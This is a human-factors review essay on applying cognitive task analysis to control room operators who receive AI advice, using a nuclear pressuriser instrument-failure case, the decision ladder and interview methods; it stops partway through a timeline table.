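# Cognitive task analysis of control room operators working with AI advisory systems

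## Control rooms, AI advice and cognitive task analysis

Cognitive task analysis is a family of interview and observation methods for describing the thinking that skilled work requires. It is an established way to study control rooms, such as those of nuclear power stations, chemical plants and power grids. In these rooms, a small crew runs a large physical process that they cannot see directly, so they rely on instruments, alarms and displays. Software based on artificial intelligence (AI) now also gives them advice, such as a likely diagnosis, a forecast or a suggested next step. Cognitive task analysis is an obvious way to study whether operators know when that advice is unreliable and what they do when it contradicts the instruments, because both questions concern how operators think. Few researchers have published such studies. Most of the methods predate the software, so analysts have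 to adapt them.

### The crew's work

An *indication* is information about the plant's state that an operator gets from an instrument, alarm or display. An *alarm* is a light, sound or message that comes on when a measured value crosses a set limit. An *abnormal procedure* is a written set of steps for a disturbance less serious than an emergency.

A training simulator exercise on a pressurised water reactor, in which water under high pressure carries heat away from the core, illustrates how a crew uses all of these. The pressuriser is a tank on the cooling circuit that holds both water and steam, and its water level is the crew's main guide to how much coolant the circuit holds. Pumps add water to the circuit (the charging flow), and another line drains it (the letdown). An automatic controller adjusts the charging flow to keep the level at its target. Three instruments, called channels,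 measure the level, but the controller uses only one of them. In the exercise, that channel's reading slowly drifted low while nothing was wrong with the reactor.

Examination papers from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC, 2013) include an examiner's timed log of what the crew did. Ninety-one seconds after the fault began, an operator reported that the pressuriser level was falling and then, in a questioning voice, that the pressure was rising. The supervisor called for immediate actions, the few steps that crews know by heart. A second operator held up a hand and said there were none to take because this was an instrument failure. About four minutes into the fault, the supervisor opened the abnormal procedure for failed level instruments. Within eight minutes, the crew had put the charging valve under manual control and switched the controller to a healthy channel. At the later briefing,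 a colleague corrected the supervisor about which mode the valve was in.

The crew monitored, diagnosed, chose a procedure and acted, cross-checking one another as they went. If water were really leaving the circuit, the steam in the pressuriser would expand and the pressure would fall. The NRC's training chapter *Westinghouse Four-Loop Design Transients* explains that water surging into the pressuriser squeezes the steam and raises the pressure. A falling level with rising pressure is therefore odd. The second operator, who raised the question, may have diagnosed the fault from that mismatch or from a glance at the other two channels, but nobody recorded which.

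This kind of work is becoming a larger part of the job. Morrow and Hughes Green (2026), in *The human factor in licensing and operating the next generation of nuclear plants*, expect operators of newer reactors to perform few manual actions during routine operation and to spend their time monitoring, diagnosing and managing exceptions.

### Kinds of AI advice, and where the tools stand in 2026

An AI advisory system is software that offers operators a diagnosis, a prediction or a recommended action and leaves the decision and the control action to them. This definition excludes AI that controls the process directly. Bye (2026), in *AI and Operational Boundaries*, describes one such system, a machine-learning agent that learned to control the level of a tank in the chemical industry where a conventional controller was inadequate.

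Advisory systems can support any phase of the operator's work. A diagnostic tool turns many indications into a list of likely causes, often ranked by probability. A procedure tool recommends an action or the section of the procedures that seems to apply. Alarm filtering reduces the flood of alarms that a large disturbance sets off, a problem that Bye traces back decades in the process industries. He also notes that operators often recognise the state of the plant from the pattern of alarms. A filter therefore changes the pattern they have learned. A language model gives a written answer to a question in ordinary words.

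What operators can learn about a tool depends on its underlying technology. Bye points out that conventional machine-learning software can, to some extent, be relied on to give the same output for the same input, while language models can state falsehoods confidently. An operator who has seen a tool misjudge a certain plant state can therefore better predict how it will handle that state next time if the tool is repeatable than if it is a language model.

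Bye also distinguishes tools inside the control loop, whose functions directly influence the plant in real time, from tools outside it, such as software for searching old event reports. But a search tool moves inside the loop as soon as someone in the control room uses its answers to decide what to do with a running plant.

The clearest example in use near the controls is SIPO, an operator support system from the Russian state nuclear company Rosatom. *"Росатом" внедряет "умную" систему поддержки операторов АЭС* (2026), from the news agency РИА Новости, reports that SIPO is in place at a new unit of the Kursk plant, after a pilot at Novovoronezh, and is being installed at Rooppur in Bangladesh. It covers 360 plant systems and up to 200 computer-based procedures. RusCable's *На Нововоронежской АЭС заработал уникальный цифровой помощник оператора* (2025) adds that SIPO warns of deviations,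 forecasts events 30 minutes ahead and displays instructions. It is hard to tell how much of this is AI. RusCable calls the whole system AI, while the head of the company that makes it told РИА Новости that it uses "weak", or applied, AI, but also listed machine learning among the developments still to come.

A second Russian tool is on trial at the Novovoronezh, Leningrad and Beloyarsk plants. It looks for early changes in equipment. According to Коммерсантъ's *Российская система на базе платформы «АтомМайнд» запущена на Нововоронежской АЭС*, it tells a specialist which parameters changed, why, and what may follow, and the specialist makes the decision.

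Language models have advanced furthest in work with documents. In August 2026, Atomic Canyon (2026) made NIVA, an assistant that answers questions from industry records and operating experience, available across the North American nuclear fleet. A troubleshooting function was still in development. The company's earlier product went into the Diablo Canyon plant in California in 2024 and was reportedly the first on-site generative AI at a US nuclear plant, according to World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet*. Language models that advise on the live state of equipment are at an earlier stage. According to Enlit World's *New AI tool could change how nuclear plant workers solve problems*, engineers at Argonne National Laboratory combined a diagnostic program, PRO-AID, with a language model. At a test facility, the combined system identified a faulty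 sensor and explained the fault to operators. Nuclearn (2026), a vendor, plans operator decision support that draws on data from plant simulators.

All of these examples are nuclear, and the accounts of them come from developers or the press. The accounts are good evidence that the tools exist, but they contain no data on what operators do when the advice is wrong.

### The three stages of cognitive task analysis

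Cognitive task analysis describes the cognitive challenges of a task and the knowledge, skills and strategies people need to do it well, according to Roth, O'Hara and colleagues' NRC report *Cognitive Task Analysis* (RIL 2020-07). The three-stage analysis normally also covers the errors people are likely to make and what contributes to them, such as a confusing display or a poor understanding of how the technology works.

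In elicitation, which Roth and colleagues call knowledge acquisition, analysts collect raw material by interviewing operators, watching them in the control room or on a simulator, and reading procedures and incident reports. They may also ask operators to think aloud, which is practical on a simulator but often impractical on a live shift. Roth and colleagues advise using more than one method where possible. Observation, for instance, is good at showing how people's actual work differs from the written procedure, including the home-made tools and workarounds that no document mentions. For the drifting channel, elicitation would start by asking what made the second operator think of an instrument failure, which is not clear from the examiner's log.

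Analysts turn the answers into a model. Some model the plant, working down from its goals to the functions that serve each goal and then to the equipment that carries out those functions. Others model the operator's thinking, often with the decision ladder, a diagram by the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen of the steps from noticing a signal to acting, including the shortcuts that experts take.

Representation puts the result into a form that designers, trainers or regulators can use. It might be a narrative, a concept map, a diagram of strategies or a computer model that runs. Often it is a table. A row for the simulator exercise could have these entries:

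- **Decision:** is the level really falling?
- **Why it is hard:** the controlling channel and the charging flow both point to a loss of water.
- **Cues that help:** the pressure, and the other two level channels.
- **Likely error:** treating the event as a leak.

The named methods cover these stages unevenly. The critical decision method, an interview that goes through one real event several times, has detailed instructions for elicitation but much less guidance on what to do with the transcript. Cognitive work analysis, a framework that grew out of Rasmussen's work, specifies what information to gather and how to represent it, but leaves the choice of interview or observation to the analyst. Analysts therefore often combine methods. They can also use the same methods in different industries. For example, Roth and colleagues include a decision ladder from a petrochemical process and a goal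 hierarchy for an operator in a power transmission and distribution centre.

Cognitive task analysis normally depends on people who already do the task, but when an AI advisory system is new there may be nobody to ask. Roth and colleagues suggest using mock-ups, simulations and lessons from comparable work such as aviation. That is sensible, but the resulting analysis is a prediction, and an analyst should check it again once operators have used the system for a while.

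### What ordinary task analysis leaves out

Plain task analysis is much older. Roth and colleagues trace it to Frederick Taylor's time-and-motion studies of factory workers in the early 1900s. The nuclear industry became more interested in it after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, during which operators struggled to understand what was happening. Morrow and Hughes Green say the purpose of task analysis is to identify what operators must perceive, decide and do. It typically produces a breakdown of the job into steps, with the information and controls each step needs. Roth and colleagues see four limitations in the traditional methods, and the drifting-channel exercise illustrates all of them.

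The methods concentrate on observable behaviour. An ordinary analysis of the exercise would list "take manual control of the charging valve" and "select an unaffected channel", and might note that someone has to diagnose the fault. It would include little about how an operator recognised an instrument failure within seconds of a colleague's puzzled remark, although everything the crew did afterwards depended on that recognition. AI advice adds to the problem because an operator who considers and rejects it may do nothing visible.

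Traditional task analysis also tends to describe the work from the point of view of designers, procedure writers and trainers. In the exercise, the abnormal procedure calls for a charging flow about 10 gallons a minute above the flow to the pump seals. The NRC examiners warn in their notes that a crew that follows this step blindly will probably "flash" the letdown, meaning the hot water in the line will boil into steam. Competent operators control the level by hand instead of keeping to that number.

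The traditional methods identify difficulty mainly when time is short or too many things happen at once. In this incident, the hard part came late. The charging controller had been in manual for about 18 minutes, and its error signal had been building up the whole time. When the crew switched it back to automatic, just after a second instrument had begun to fail, the valve closed rapidly and several alarms came in. A step list has one line for this, "return level control to automatic", but to do it safely an operator has to know how the controller behaves after a long spell in manual.

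Last, step-by-step methods suit planned work, such as changing over the valves in a system, but fit unanticipated events badly. A failed level channel has its own procedure, but there may well be none for a failure in which the software also recommends a different diagnosis. Without a procedure, there is no agreed sequence of steps to analyse.

Roth and colleagues argue for these limitations from the nature of the methods, without a trial comparing the two kinds of analysis on the same task. Their argument seems sound to the extent that a task depends on thinking, and a valve line-up may not require much. They do not want to replace ordinary task analysis. An analyst still needs the list of steps and indications, if only to know where to ask questions.

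### An invented case: the pressuriser and the wrong diagnosis

The following invented case adds an AI advisory system to the drifting channel from the exercise. The figures come from the NRC training chapter, whose compilers recorded them on a simulator of the Trojan plant and warn that small differences in settings could change how a real plant responds.

A pressurised water reactor is running at full power with the pressuriser level at its set value of 61.5 per cent. Over about ten minutes, the controlling level channel drifts towards zero. The controller responds to the false reading by steadily opening the charging valve. When the reading drops below 17 per cent, valves close automatically and isolate the letdown line. Water is now entering at the maximum rate with no letdown to balance it, so the true level rises. The AI advisory system receives the low level reading and the high charging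 flow, a combination that usually accompanies a loss of coolant, and displays "coolant leak".

This is wrong advice, meaning an AI diagnosis or recommendation that does not match the true state of the plant. The two seemingly separate inputs are one piece of evidence, since the charging flow is high only because the controller is acting on the same faulty channel.

| Indication | In the invented case | With a leak from the coolant piping |
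|---|---|---|
| Controlling level channel | Falls | Falls |
| Charging flow | Rises to maximum | Rises |
| Letdown | Isolates | Isolates if the level drops far enough |
| Tank that feeds the charging pumps | Level falls | Level falls |
| Other two level channels | Rise | Fall |
| Pressuriser pressure | Holds or rises | Falls |
| Sump that collects water in the reactor building | Steady | Rises |
| Radiation monitors in the reactor building | Normal | Rise |

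Half of the rows in the table fit a leak, so a crew that looks for support for the advice will find it. To see that the advice is wrong, the crew has to check the lower half of the table.

If the crew selects a healthy channel before the reading reaches 17 per cent, letdown never isolates and the event is only a nuisance. If the crew accepts the diagnosis, it has a reason to keep the charging flow high, because in a real leak that flow replaces the missing water. The true level then climbs to 92 per cent, where the two good channels trip the reactor. The protection system works, so the mistake is expensive but not disastrous. The pressuriser will still eventually fill if charging continues and letdown stays shut.

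At Three Mile Island, a relief valve at the top of the pressuriser stuck open, and the indicated level rose while the reactor was losing coolant. An operator who knows this history will not dismiss "coolant leak" just because two channels are rising. Pressure is the better clue because it falls when the valve sticks open but does not fall in the invented case.

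## Theory: how AI advice changes the operator's task

In the invented pressuriser case, a crew either notices that the diagnosis is wrong or acts on it. To work out what the advice adds to the crew's job, an analyst first needs a description of the job without the advice. Rasmussen's decision ladder provides one, and two studies published in 2026 use it to design automation for nuclear control rooms.

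### The decision ladder

The ladder has two legs. Going up the left one, the operator works out what is happening. Going down the right one, the operator plans and acts. At the top, the operator weighs goals against each other. Each step is an activity that leaves the operator with a piece of knowledge that the next step needs. Versions differ in their wording, but the steps are roughly these:

| Step | What the operator does | What the operator then has |
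|---|---|---|
| 1. Activation | Notices that something needs attention | An alert |
| 2. Observation | Reads instruments, alarms and displays | A set of observations |
| 3. Identification | Works out what condition would produce them | The state of the plant |
| 4. Interpretation | Predicts what that state will lead to | The likely consequences |
| 5. Evaluation | Weighs the consequences against goals such as safety and output | A target state |
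| 6. Task definition | Decides what change would bring the plant to the target | A task |
| 7. Planning | Chooses or works out the steps | A procedure |
| 8. Execution | Carries out the steps | A changed plant |

Experts rarely go through every step on the ladder, and Rasmussen drew their shortcuts as lines across it. A *leap* joins two pieces of knowledge directly. For example, an operator who has seen an alarm pattern many times knows the state of the plant without working it out. A *shunt* runs from an activity to knowledge further along, as when an operator who is still reading the instruments recognises what has to be done. The ladder is a template for recording what somebody did, so an analyst can use it without believing that people think in eight orderly steps.

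### The pressuriser case without AI advice

Suppose first that the control room has no AI advisory system. The controlling level channel drifts far enough from its set value to trigger an alarm, which is the activation. An operator looks at the three level channels, the charging flow and the pressure. One channel is falling while the other two are rising and the pressure is steady, so the operator identifies the falling channel as faulty. If nobody intervenes, the true level will climb until the reactor trips. The crew wants to stay at power with a normal level, so the task is to take the controller off the faulty channel. The abnormal procedure gives the steps, and an operator carries them out.

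The crew in the simulator exercise seems to have skipped several of these rungs. The operator who held up a hand went from a colleague's puzzled remark to "instrument failure" in seconds, then immediately concluded that there were no immediate actions to take. The operator could reach the second conclusion so quickly because training had covered which events have immediate actions. The crew also had little need to weigh safety against output, since the procedure's writers had already done so.

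Even with the shortcuts, the crew did all the work between the alert and the diagnosis, so at least one person in the room had some idea of the evidence behind the diagnosis.

### The same case with advice

Now the screen shows "coolant leak". The software has done its own observing (a low level reading and a high charging flow) and its own identifying, and it gives the operator a plant state, the third rung of the ladder. An operator who has only just noticed the alarm can leap directly to that state.

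The operator's own expertise determines what happens next, and it can do harm here. Crews train heavily for leaks. Once an operator accepts the software's two-word message that water is leaving the circuit, well-practised shortcuts from that training lead down the right leg of the decision ladder to the task of keeping water going in.

An operator who also reads the instruments has two candidate states to consider, a leak and a failed channel. The decision ladder has no step for a second diagnosis from another source. Most of the tasks that AI advice adds fall between identification and interpretation.

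Other tools enter the ladder at other points. An alarm filter changes activation and observation, while a forecast covers interpretation. A procedure tool that recommends "enter the leak procedure" enters on the right leg of the ladder. Its recommendation is harder to check because the operator must first work out which diagnosis would justify it. Advice that enters further along the ladder generally rests on more reasoning that the operator hasn't seen.

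### The tasks that advice adds

The operator has to do all of these tasks whether the advice is right or wrong, because they cannot tell in advance which it is.

One of the operator's tasks is to judge whether the AI's advice is credible. In *Cognitive Technologies*, a 1985 article on the expert systems of the time, Woods suggested two kinds of clue. The output may look odd for this type of problem, or the operator may remember that the machine usually goes wrong in this situation. To use the second clue, the operator must know something about the conditions under which the advice becomes unreliable. Woods wrote that very little was known about how well people could filter advice this way.

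A percentage beside the diagnosis may not help much. Woods pointed out that the methods behind such scores often justify only a ranking, but the display makes the differences between scores look meaningful. "Leak 80, instrument fault 20" might then mean only that the leak ranked first. It is also unclear whether the advice is the most likely cause or a less likely one with worse consequences.

The operator also has to check the advice against the instruments. One way is to diagnose the event independently and compare the two answers, but Woods objected that this makes the operator and the software redundant, when a more diverse arrangement might be more reliable. In the pressuriser case, the charging flow seems to confirm the leak, but it is not independent evidence because the software has already used it. To choose a useful check, the operator has to know which indications went into the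 advice, which was unnecessary before the software was introduced.

The operator also has to decide how long to go on checking. Woods suggested modelling the filtering with signal detection theory, the statistical account of how people tell a signal from noise. It describes an operator by two quantities: how well the operator can tell right advice from wrong, and how much evidence the operator wants before rejecting it. The second can be worked out for an ideal decision maker who minimises expected cost. Write *E* for what the instruments show. Rejecting the advice is then the better choice only if

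P(E if the advice is wrong) ÷ P(E if it is right) > [P(right) ÷ P(wrong)] × [cost of rejecting right advice ÷ cost of accepting wrong advice]

Here P(right) and P(wrong) are the chances that the advice is right or wrong before the operator looks at *E*. Suppose, with invented figures, that "coolant leak" messages are right 95 per cent of the time, and that dismissing a real leak is ten times as bad as acting on a false one. The right-hand side is then 19 × 10 = 190, so rejecting the message makes sense only if the readings are at least 190 times as likely when the advice is wrong as when it is right. If the messages are right only half the time, the figure drops to 10.

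Two healthy channels rising while the pressure holds steady might well meet the higher threshold, because a piping leak causes neither. One odd reading probably would not. So an operator who keeps the charging flow up for another minute while looking further may be behaving sensibly, although an observer who knows the answer could score this as over-reliance (following wrong advice). Operators cannot do this calculation at the controls, but the example shows how much depends on the tool's record with this particular message, which they may never have seen.

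Checking the advice also takes time, and the pressuriser crew has only minutes before the letdown isolates. Correct advice that the operator accepts quickly saves time, which is a large part of the reason for installing the system. When the advice is wrong, the operator spends some of the available minutes on the software instead of the plant.

The last task that AI advice adds is explaining a rejection to the crew. In the exercise, a raised hand and a short remark were enough. If the display had shown "coolant leak", the same operator would have had to say why it was wrong, perhaps to a supervisor who had already opened the leak procedure. Woods described this as a *double bind*, in which the operator is responsible for the outcome and may overrule the machine in principle, but may not have the authority in practice. In hindsight, the operator is at fault for rejecting correct advice, for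 following wrong advice, or for rightly distrusting the advice but then failing to handle the event. Woods expected some people to escape by always rejecting the machine's output, and others by never overruling it. People who refer a problem to a human specialist generally avoid the bind, because they hand over the responsibility and the authority together.

Operators need some expertise in diagnosis to filter out poor advice, but over time, those who mostly accept finished diagnoses get less practice at making them.

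### What language models add

A diagnostic tool displays its answer unprompted, but an operator usually has to ask a language model a question, and the wording can contain a diagnosis. "Where is the coolant going?" presupposes a leak, while "Why is the level reading falling?" allows for a failed instrument. To ask the better question, the operator must already have worked through part of the decision ladder.

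In *Trustworthiness and Trust*, Yamani, Jackson and colleagues (2025) call asking about a plant's current state through a chat window a fundamental shift from collecting the sensor data by hand. They note that operators' questions can vary in detail, that replies may be irrelevant, and that the wording of a prompt affects how reliable the answer is.

The operator then has to judge a fluent answer. In the pressuriser case, a language model might explain that a falling level together with a high charging flow is typical of a loss of coolant. This would be true of leaks in general, but the explanation would still rest on the single faulty channel, and it could persuade a crew more easily than a bare label. Yamani and colleagues point out that an operator who misses an error may draw a wrong conclusion, while one who notices it may trust the system less afterwards. They expect knowledge of reactor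 operation to affect how people understand the answers, and experienced users to anticipate particular risks when an answer contradicts their expectations.

One remedy is to have the software look up its answer in an external collection, such as incident reports, so that the operator can check the source as well as the answer. This adds reading, and Yamani and colleagues warn that too much retrieved material can bury the important message. Woods's second clue, remembering where the machine usually goes wrong, also helps less with a language model, because its answers are less repeatable.

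This account of language models rests mostly on argument. Yamani and colleagues reviewed 41 papers on trust in automation and AI and found that researchers had not yet studied how the particular risks of nuclear operation relate to trust in language models.

### The UNIST diagnosis module

The most direct attempt to get from the ladder to a working display comes from the Ulsan National Institute of Science and Technology (UNIST) in South Korea. Cho and Lee (2026), in *Cognitive-Based State Diagnosis Module for Operator Decision Support in Nuclear Power Plants*, combined the ladder with ATHEANA, a method that the NRC developed for analysing human error. ATHEANA divides an operator's work in an abnormal event into four stages. For each stage, Cho and Lee list errors that operators could make and information that could help to prevent them:

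| Stage | Possible error | Supporting information |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring and detection | Missing a critical alarm among too many; misjudging readings from a faulty sensor | Whether the entry conditions of an abnormal procedure hold; results of signal validation |
| Situation assessment | Confusing the cause of the event | Diagnostic results and the reasons for them |
| Response planning | Responding late after misjudging the time available | Time left before a trip; forecast of key variables |
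| Response implementation | Omitting a procedure, making a wrong manipulation, responding late | Support for actions, based on procedures and on recovering plant functions |

The module covers only the first two stages. Cho and Lee sort its information into seven categories: the alert, the diagnostic result, other candidate diagnoses, the reasons for a diagnosis, the time left before a trip, the entry conditions of the procedures, and signal validation (checking whether an instrument is faulty). They argue that a good display has to support the middle rungs of the ladder, where operators identify a state and compare candidates, and not just give a final answer.

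The display always shows the state of the plant, the alarms, the top diagnosis and whether the matching procedure's entry conditions hold. The operator has to request most other information, including the other possible diagnoses with their confidence levels, the trends, and the plant variables that contributed to the diagnosis. A coloured plant diagram marks the systems that contributed most.

Cho and Lee's table lists only errors that operators can make without AI. It has no row for accepting a wrong AI diagnosis or rejecting a correct one. Yet their introduction explains that an AI diagnosis can be wrong because a model can behave unpredictably in situations outside its training data, react badly to signals from faulty instruments, and perform worse in a real plant than on the simulator data used to train it. An analyst who uses the table should add rows for these two errors.

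If the module made the same mistake as the invented system in the pressuriser case, its top panel would show the leak in yellow, and the operator would have to select that panel to see any alternative. An entry condition that depended on the faulty channel would also show as true. Signal validation could alert the crew to the fault, but the display shows the validation result only when the module has found a fault. If the module missed a slow drift, that part of the screen would be blank, and the crew could easily take this to mean that the signals were sound.

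A deeper problem is that Cho and Lee associate an AI model with each element of information, including those operators would use to verify the diagnosis. They see it as an advantage that operators can do everything on one screen. The detail panel does show real values and trends, so a careful operator could find the two rising channels there, but an independent check may require looking away from the module.

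Cho and Lee expect the display to reduce mental load and speed up judgement, but they derived it from theory and did not test it with operators. They plan to connect the module to a plant simulator and measure operators' situation awareness, response time and diagnostic accuracy.

### An experiment that graded automation by the ladder

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Human-Computer Collaboration in Nuclear Control Rooms*, drew a decision ladder for control room operators and divided it into levels of automation, according to the activities and pieces of knowledge on the ladder. From these levels they built schemes with different degrees of automation. They then ran an experiment comparing the schemes' effects on operators' performance in a simulated task of controlling a steam generator, the heat exchanger in which heat from the reactor boils water into steam. Schemes D7 ("consensual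 operation") and D8 ("high automation") had the best combined effectiveness.

The result is useful evidence that the ladder has practical value, but weaker evidence about advice. The task was to control equipment, whereas the pressuriser crew has to diagnose a fault. A highly automated scheme may also do more than advise. And a ranking of whole schemes cannot show whether an operator under D7 checked each proposal or simply agreed to it.

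### One joint system or one more source of information

The list of added tasks is based on the assumption that advice changes the operator's job. In the 1980s, Woods and the psychologist Erik Hollnagel went further, arguing that an operator and a machine that reasons about the same problem form a *joint cognitive system*, and that designers should model and evaluate the two together. Even if each performs well alone, they may perform poorly together. Woods warned that a person paired with a poorly designed adviser could do worse than the machine alone.

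Woods criticized a common way of building expert systems, programs meant to solve problems as a human specialist would. Developers concentrated on getting the machine's answers right and left the user to gather data for it and filter out its bad answers. He compared this with research on how people advise one another. In studies of computer users and the specialists who helped them, meetings were successful when both parties worked out what the problem was, and unsatisfactory when the specialist asked for facts, thought, and announced a solution, often to a problem slightly different from the user's real one.

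*Human Interaction with an Intelligent Machine* (Roth, Bennett and Woods, 1987) is an early study of technicians who diagnosed faults with an expert system. The system ran the session by question and answer. The technicians supplied the data and did any reasoning of their own in parallel with the dialogue. This arrangement proved very brittle. When a situation is novel, someone makes a mistake in following the instructions or the program has a bug, someone has to notice the problem and recover, and the technicians' role in the dialogue gave them little support for that.

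How far this carries over to a control room is debatable. The advisory system in the pressuriser case reads the sensors itself, so the operator no longer gathers its data but still has to filter its answers. If the system were a language model that depended on the operator to type in the facts, the operator would have to do both.

The opposing view is that AI advice only adds a source of information to an unchanged task. Operators already deal with alarms, colleagues and phone calls from people out in the plant, any of which can be wrong. On this view, the AI is one more thing to look at on the observation rung, so an analyst could add a line to an existing task analysis.

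From analyses of an automatic monitor followed by a human decision maker, Woods concluded that the monitor's output is better treated as evidence for the person to weigh than as a solution to accept or reject. GridOptions, an AI tool in use in a power grid control room, takes a similar approach. It offers operators several plans for relieving overloaded lines and lists the advantages and disadvantages of each. In *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*, Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues (2025) say that giving operators evidence for and against a range of options draws on their expertise and reduces both over-reliance and under-reliance (rejecting correct advice), but they do not report an experiment on that point.

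But operators still have to understand a source of evidence. The analyses that Woods cited also found that even a sensitive monitor's output quickly loses value as evidence if the monitor is biased towards or against certain events, and developers have good reason to bias a leak detector towards leaks. Leyli-abadi and colleagues accordingly argue that operators need a mental model, or working idea of how a system behaves, that covers the AI's capabilities and limitations, among other things. Operators need to know how a gauge fails, too, but a gauge gives them a measurement, on the second rung, while a diagnosis arrives on the third and may end the search for measurements.

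The disagreement therefore depends on whether operators read the instruments in the same way after they have seen the advice, which can be observed. If they do, the task has changed little. Woods raised the same question about fixation, the tendency to stick with a first diagnosis, when he asked whether a machine that offers its own solution would widen or narrow the operator's search for alternatives. He did not have the answer.

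In *What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us*, a review by NRC staff, Dickerson, Watkins and colleagues expect the automation of new plants to shift operators' roles and create a need for new information. That favours the joint view, but they are writing about highly automated plants, where much more changes than when an adviser is added. The joint view is still the safer starting point for an analyst, because someone who assumes that the task has not changed is unlikely to ask the questions that would reveal a change.

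### What the ladder cannot settle

To catch wrong advice, operators must judge it, check it, decide when to stop and defend their conclusion, but the theory does not imply that they will. The ladder allows an operator to go straight from "coolant leak" to the charging valve, or to ignore the screen, read the pressure and hold up a hand as before. A crew may have stopped checking after seeing forty correct diagnoses in a row, or stopped looking at the tool at all after seeing two bad ones.

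Operators may also do things that are not on the list. They might ask a language model the same question twice in different words, or glance at the advice only after deciding for themselves, so that they have something to tell the supervisor. These habits develop on shift, and an analyst working from a diagram would be unlikely to predict them. The order of events also matters, because an operator who diagnosed the failed channel before reading the advice did a different task from one who read it first. Both might still select the same healthy channel, and the control room's records could look identical.

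## Interviews about past events

Analysts must interview operators when control room records can't show how the operators reached a decision. The most developed interview technique is the critical decision method, in which the analyst takes the operator through one real event several times.

The psychologist Gary Klein and two colleagues developed the critical decision method during a project with fire commanders for the US Army, according to the *Critical Decision Method* page on Klein's website. Klein, Calderwood and MacGregor described the procedure in 1989, by which time interviewers had also used it with tank platoon leaders, paramedics, structural engineers and computer programmers. Klein and MacGregor's Army report *Knowledge Elicitation of Recognition-Primed Decision Making* (1988) explains that the method concentrates on unusual events because expertise often shows only on problems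 that most trained people in a field rarely meet.

Adapting the method to AI advice means extrapolating from these uses and from studies in neighbouring industries. The adapted questions and procedures remain untested.

### Four passes through one event

Roth and colleagues divide the interview into four "sweeps". In the first, the interviewer and the operator choose a difficult event from the operator's experience, and the operator recounts it. In the second, they build a timeline together. In the third, the deepening sweep, they return to the points where the operator made a decision, and the interviewer uses probes, which are prepared questions about things like the cues the operator noticed, the goals that mattered and the options that came to mind. In the last, the interviewer asks "what if" questions, which change a detail of the event or put a less experienced person in the operator's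 place.

In a deepening sweep on the simulator exercise with the drifting channel, the interviewer might spend ten minutes on the few seconds between the puzzled remark and the raised hand.

The result is often a table of decisions, with rows like the one for the drifting channel and a further column for training or displays that might help. Roth and colleagues reproduce an example on naval air defence from Hoffman, Crandall and Shadbolt (1998). They warn that the method depends on what people can put into words. It is weaker on automatic skills, such as recognising an alarm pattern at a glance, and on circumstances that the operator never noticed or didn't think worth mentioning.

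Interviews about past events can reveal facts that an ordinary investigation misses. In *Operator Decision Making in the Minerals Industry*, Horberry, Cooke and colleagues (2011) interviewed ten operators of mobile equipment at Australian coal mines about incidents and near misses, and compared some of the interviews with the mines' own reports. In one incident, a haul truck drove into an overhead chute with its tray raised. The interview revealed that sun glare may have hidden the warning on the display, and that the driver had set off from a parking bay beyond the hanging balls that warn of low structures. The mine's report included neither fact. Going back over the incident in later sweeps of the interview added little when the decision was simple, as when an operator saw smoke and pressed the fire suppression button. Similarly, if an AI message was absurd and everybody ignored it, a story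 and a timeline are probably enough.

### What 13 ship operators remembered

The closest study to a control room with AI advice concerns ship operators. A dynamic positioning system is a computer that holds a vessel in place, for instance beside an oil installation, by controlling its propellers and thrusters. The operator supervises the system and takes over when it fails. In *Characteristics of Dynamic Positioning Operators' Situation Awareness and Decision Making*, Øvergård, Sorensen and colleagues (2021) interviewed 13 operators, who had nearly 13 years' experience with these systems on average, using an approach based on the critical decision method. They asked each operator to describe two critical incidents. Two operators could recall only one, so the study collected 24 incidents.

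| What the operators reported | Incidents (of 24) |
|---|---|
| Identified the initiating cause during the event | 10 |
| Learned the cause only afterwards | 14 |
| Realised that there was a problem | 19 |
| Realised that there was a problem without knowing the cause | 9 |
| Expected the incident before it happened | 5 |
| Followed the set procedure | 18 |
| Found a more efficient way within the procedure | 3 |
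| Knowingly broke the procedure | 3 |

In more than half of the incidents, the operators recovered the ship without knowing what had gone wrong. They mostly did this by following procedures that don't require a diagnosis, such as withdrawing from the installation.

An AI diagnosis is likely to arrive when the operator knows that something is wrong but not what. It suggests a cause to someone who might otherwise have carried on safely without knowing one. An interviewer should therefore ask separately when the operator knew that something was wrong and when they thought they knew what it was. If asked only for "the diagnosis", the operator may describe a cause they discovered later as if they had known it during the event.

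The study is a limited guide to AI advice because a dynamic positioning system controls the ship and doesn't advise its operators. Øvergård and colleagues defined critical incidents as ones in which an accident could be avoided, and all 24 ended without one, so the interviews can't show how the operators' thinking differed in incidents that ended in accidents. The sessions lasted about an hour, which leaves perhaps half an hour per incident. Øvergård and colleagues decline to draw causal conclusions from recollections.

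### Finding events in which the advice was wrong

The usual opening, "tell me about a difficult case", works badly for AI advice, because operators can only offer the cases they noticed.

| | Crew followed the advice | Crew rejected the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice was right** | Ordinary work, soon forgotten | Under-reliance, which the crew may learn of later |
| **Advice was wrong** | Over-reliance, which the crew may never have noticed | A good catch, which the crew remembers |

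Suppose a tool displays 400 diagnoses in a year and 20 are wrong. Crews reject 12 of the 20 and follow the other 8, with no serious consequences. An analyst who asks for memorable cases will hear about the 12 and conclude that operators catch wrong advice, although they missed 40% of it.

Choosing events from records instead of from memory lets the analyst find AI errors that the crew did not notice. The analyst lists what the AI displayed over some months and compares it with the causes that the plant later established, using work orders, calibration records and event reports. The mismatches are candidates for interviews. Some events in which the advice was right are worth including too, because otherwise operators will soon work out that an invitation to an interview means the software was wrong, and will arrive already sceptical of its advice.

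Comparing the AI's diagnosis with the true cause of an event is possible only if somebody found that cause, and many small disturbances clear up before anyone does. Worse, a technician may have copied the AI's diagnosis into the work order, in which case the comparison will show agreement even if the diagnosis was wrong. An operator may also remember almost nothing of an event that seemed ordinary at the time.

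Choosing interviewees needs similar care. Klein and MacGregor point out that organisations tend to equate expertise with rank or years of service, and that the best people are often too busy to interview. Someone with 25 years on the plant may have had the AI tool for only three months, so a sample should include people who know the plant well and people who have used the tool a lot.

### The timeline, with the AI's output on it

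Hoffman (2005), in *Protocols for Cognitive Task Analysis*, provides the simplest form of timeline, a sheet with one column for the time and one for the event, which the interviewee then corrects. For AI advice, the analyst can split the event column so that plant indications, AI outputs and the crew's actions stand side by side. Here is a timeline for the pressuriser case, with invented times and a crew that catches the fault early:

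| Time (min:s) | Plant | AI output | Crew |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0:00 | Controlling level channel begins to drift down from 61.5 per cent | None | None |
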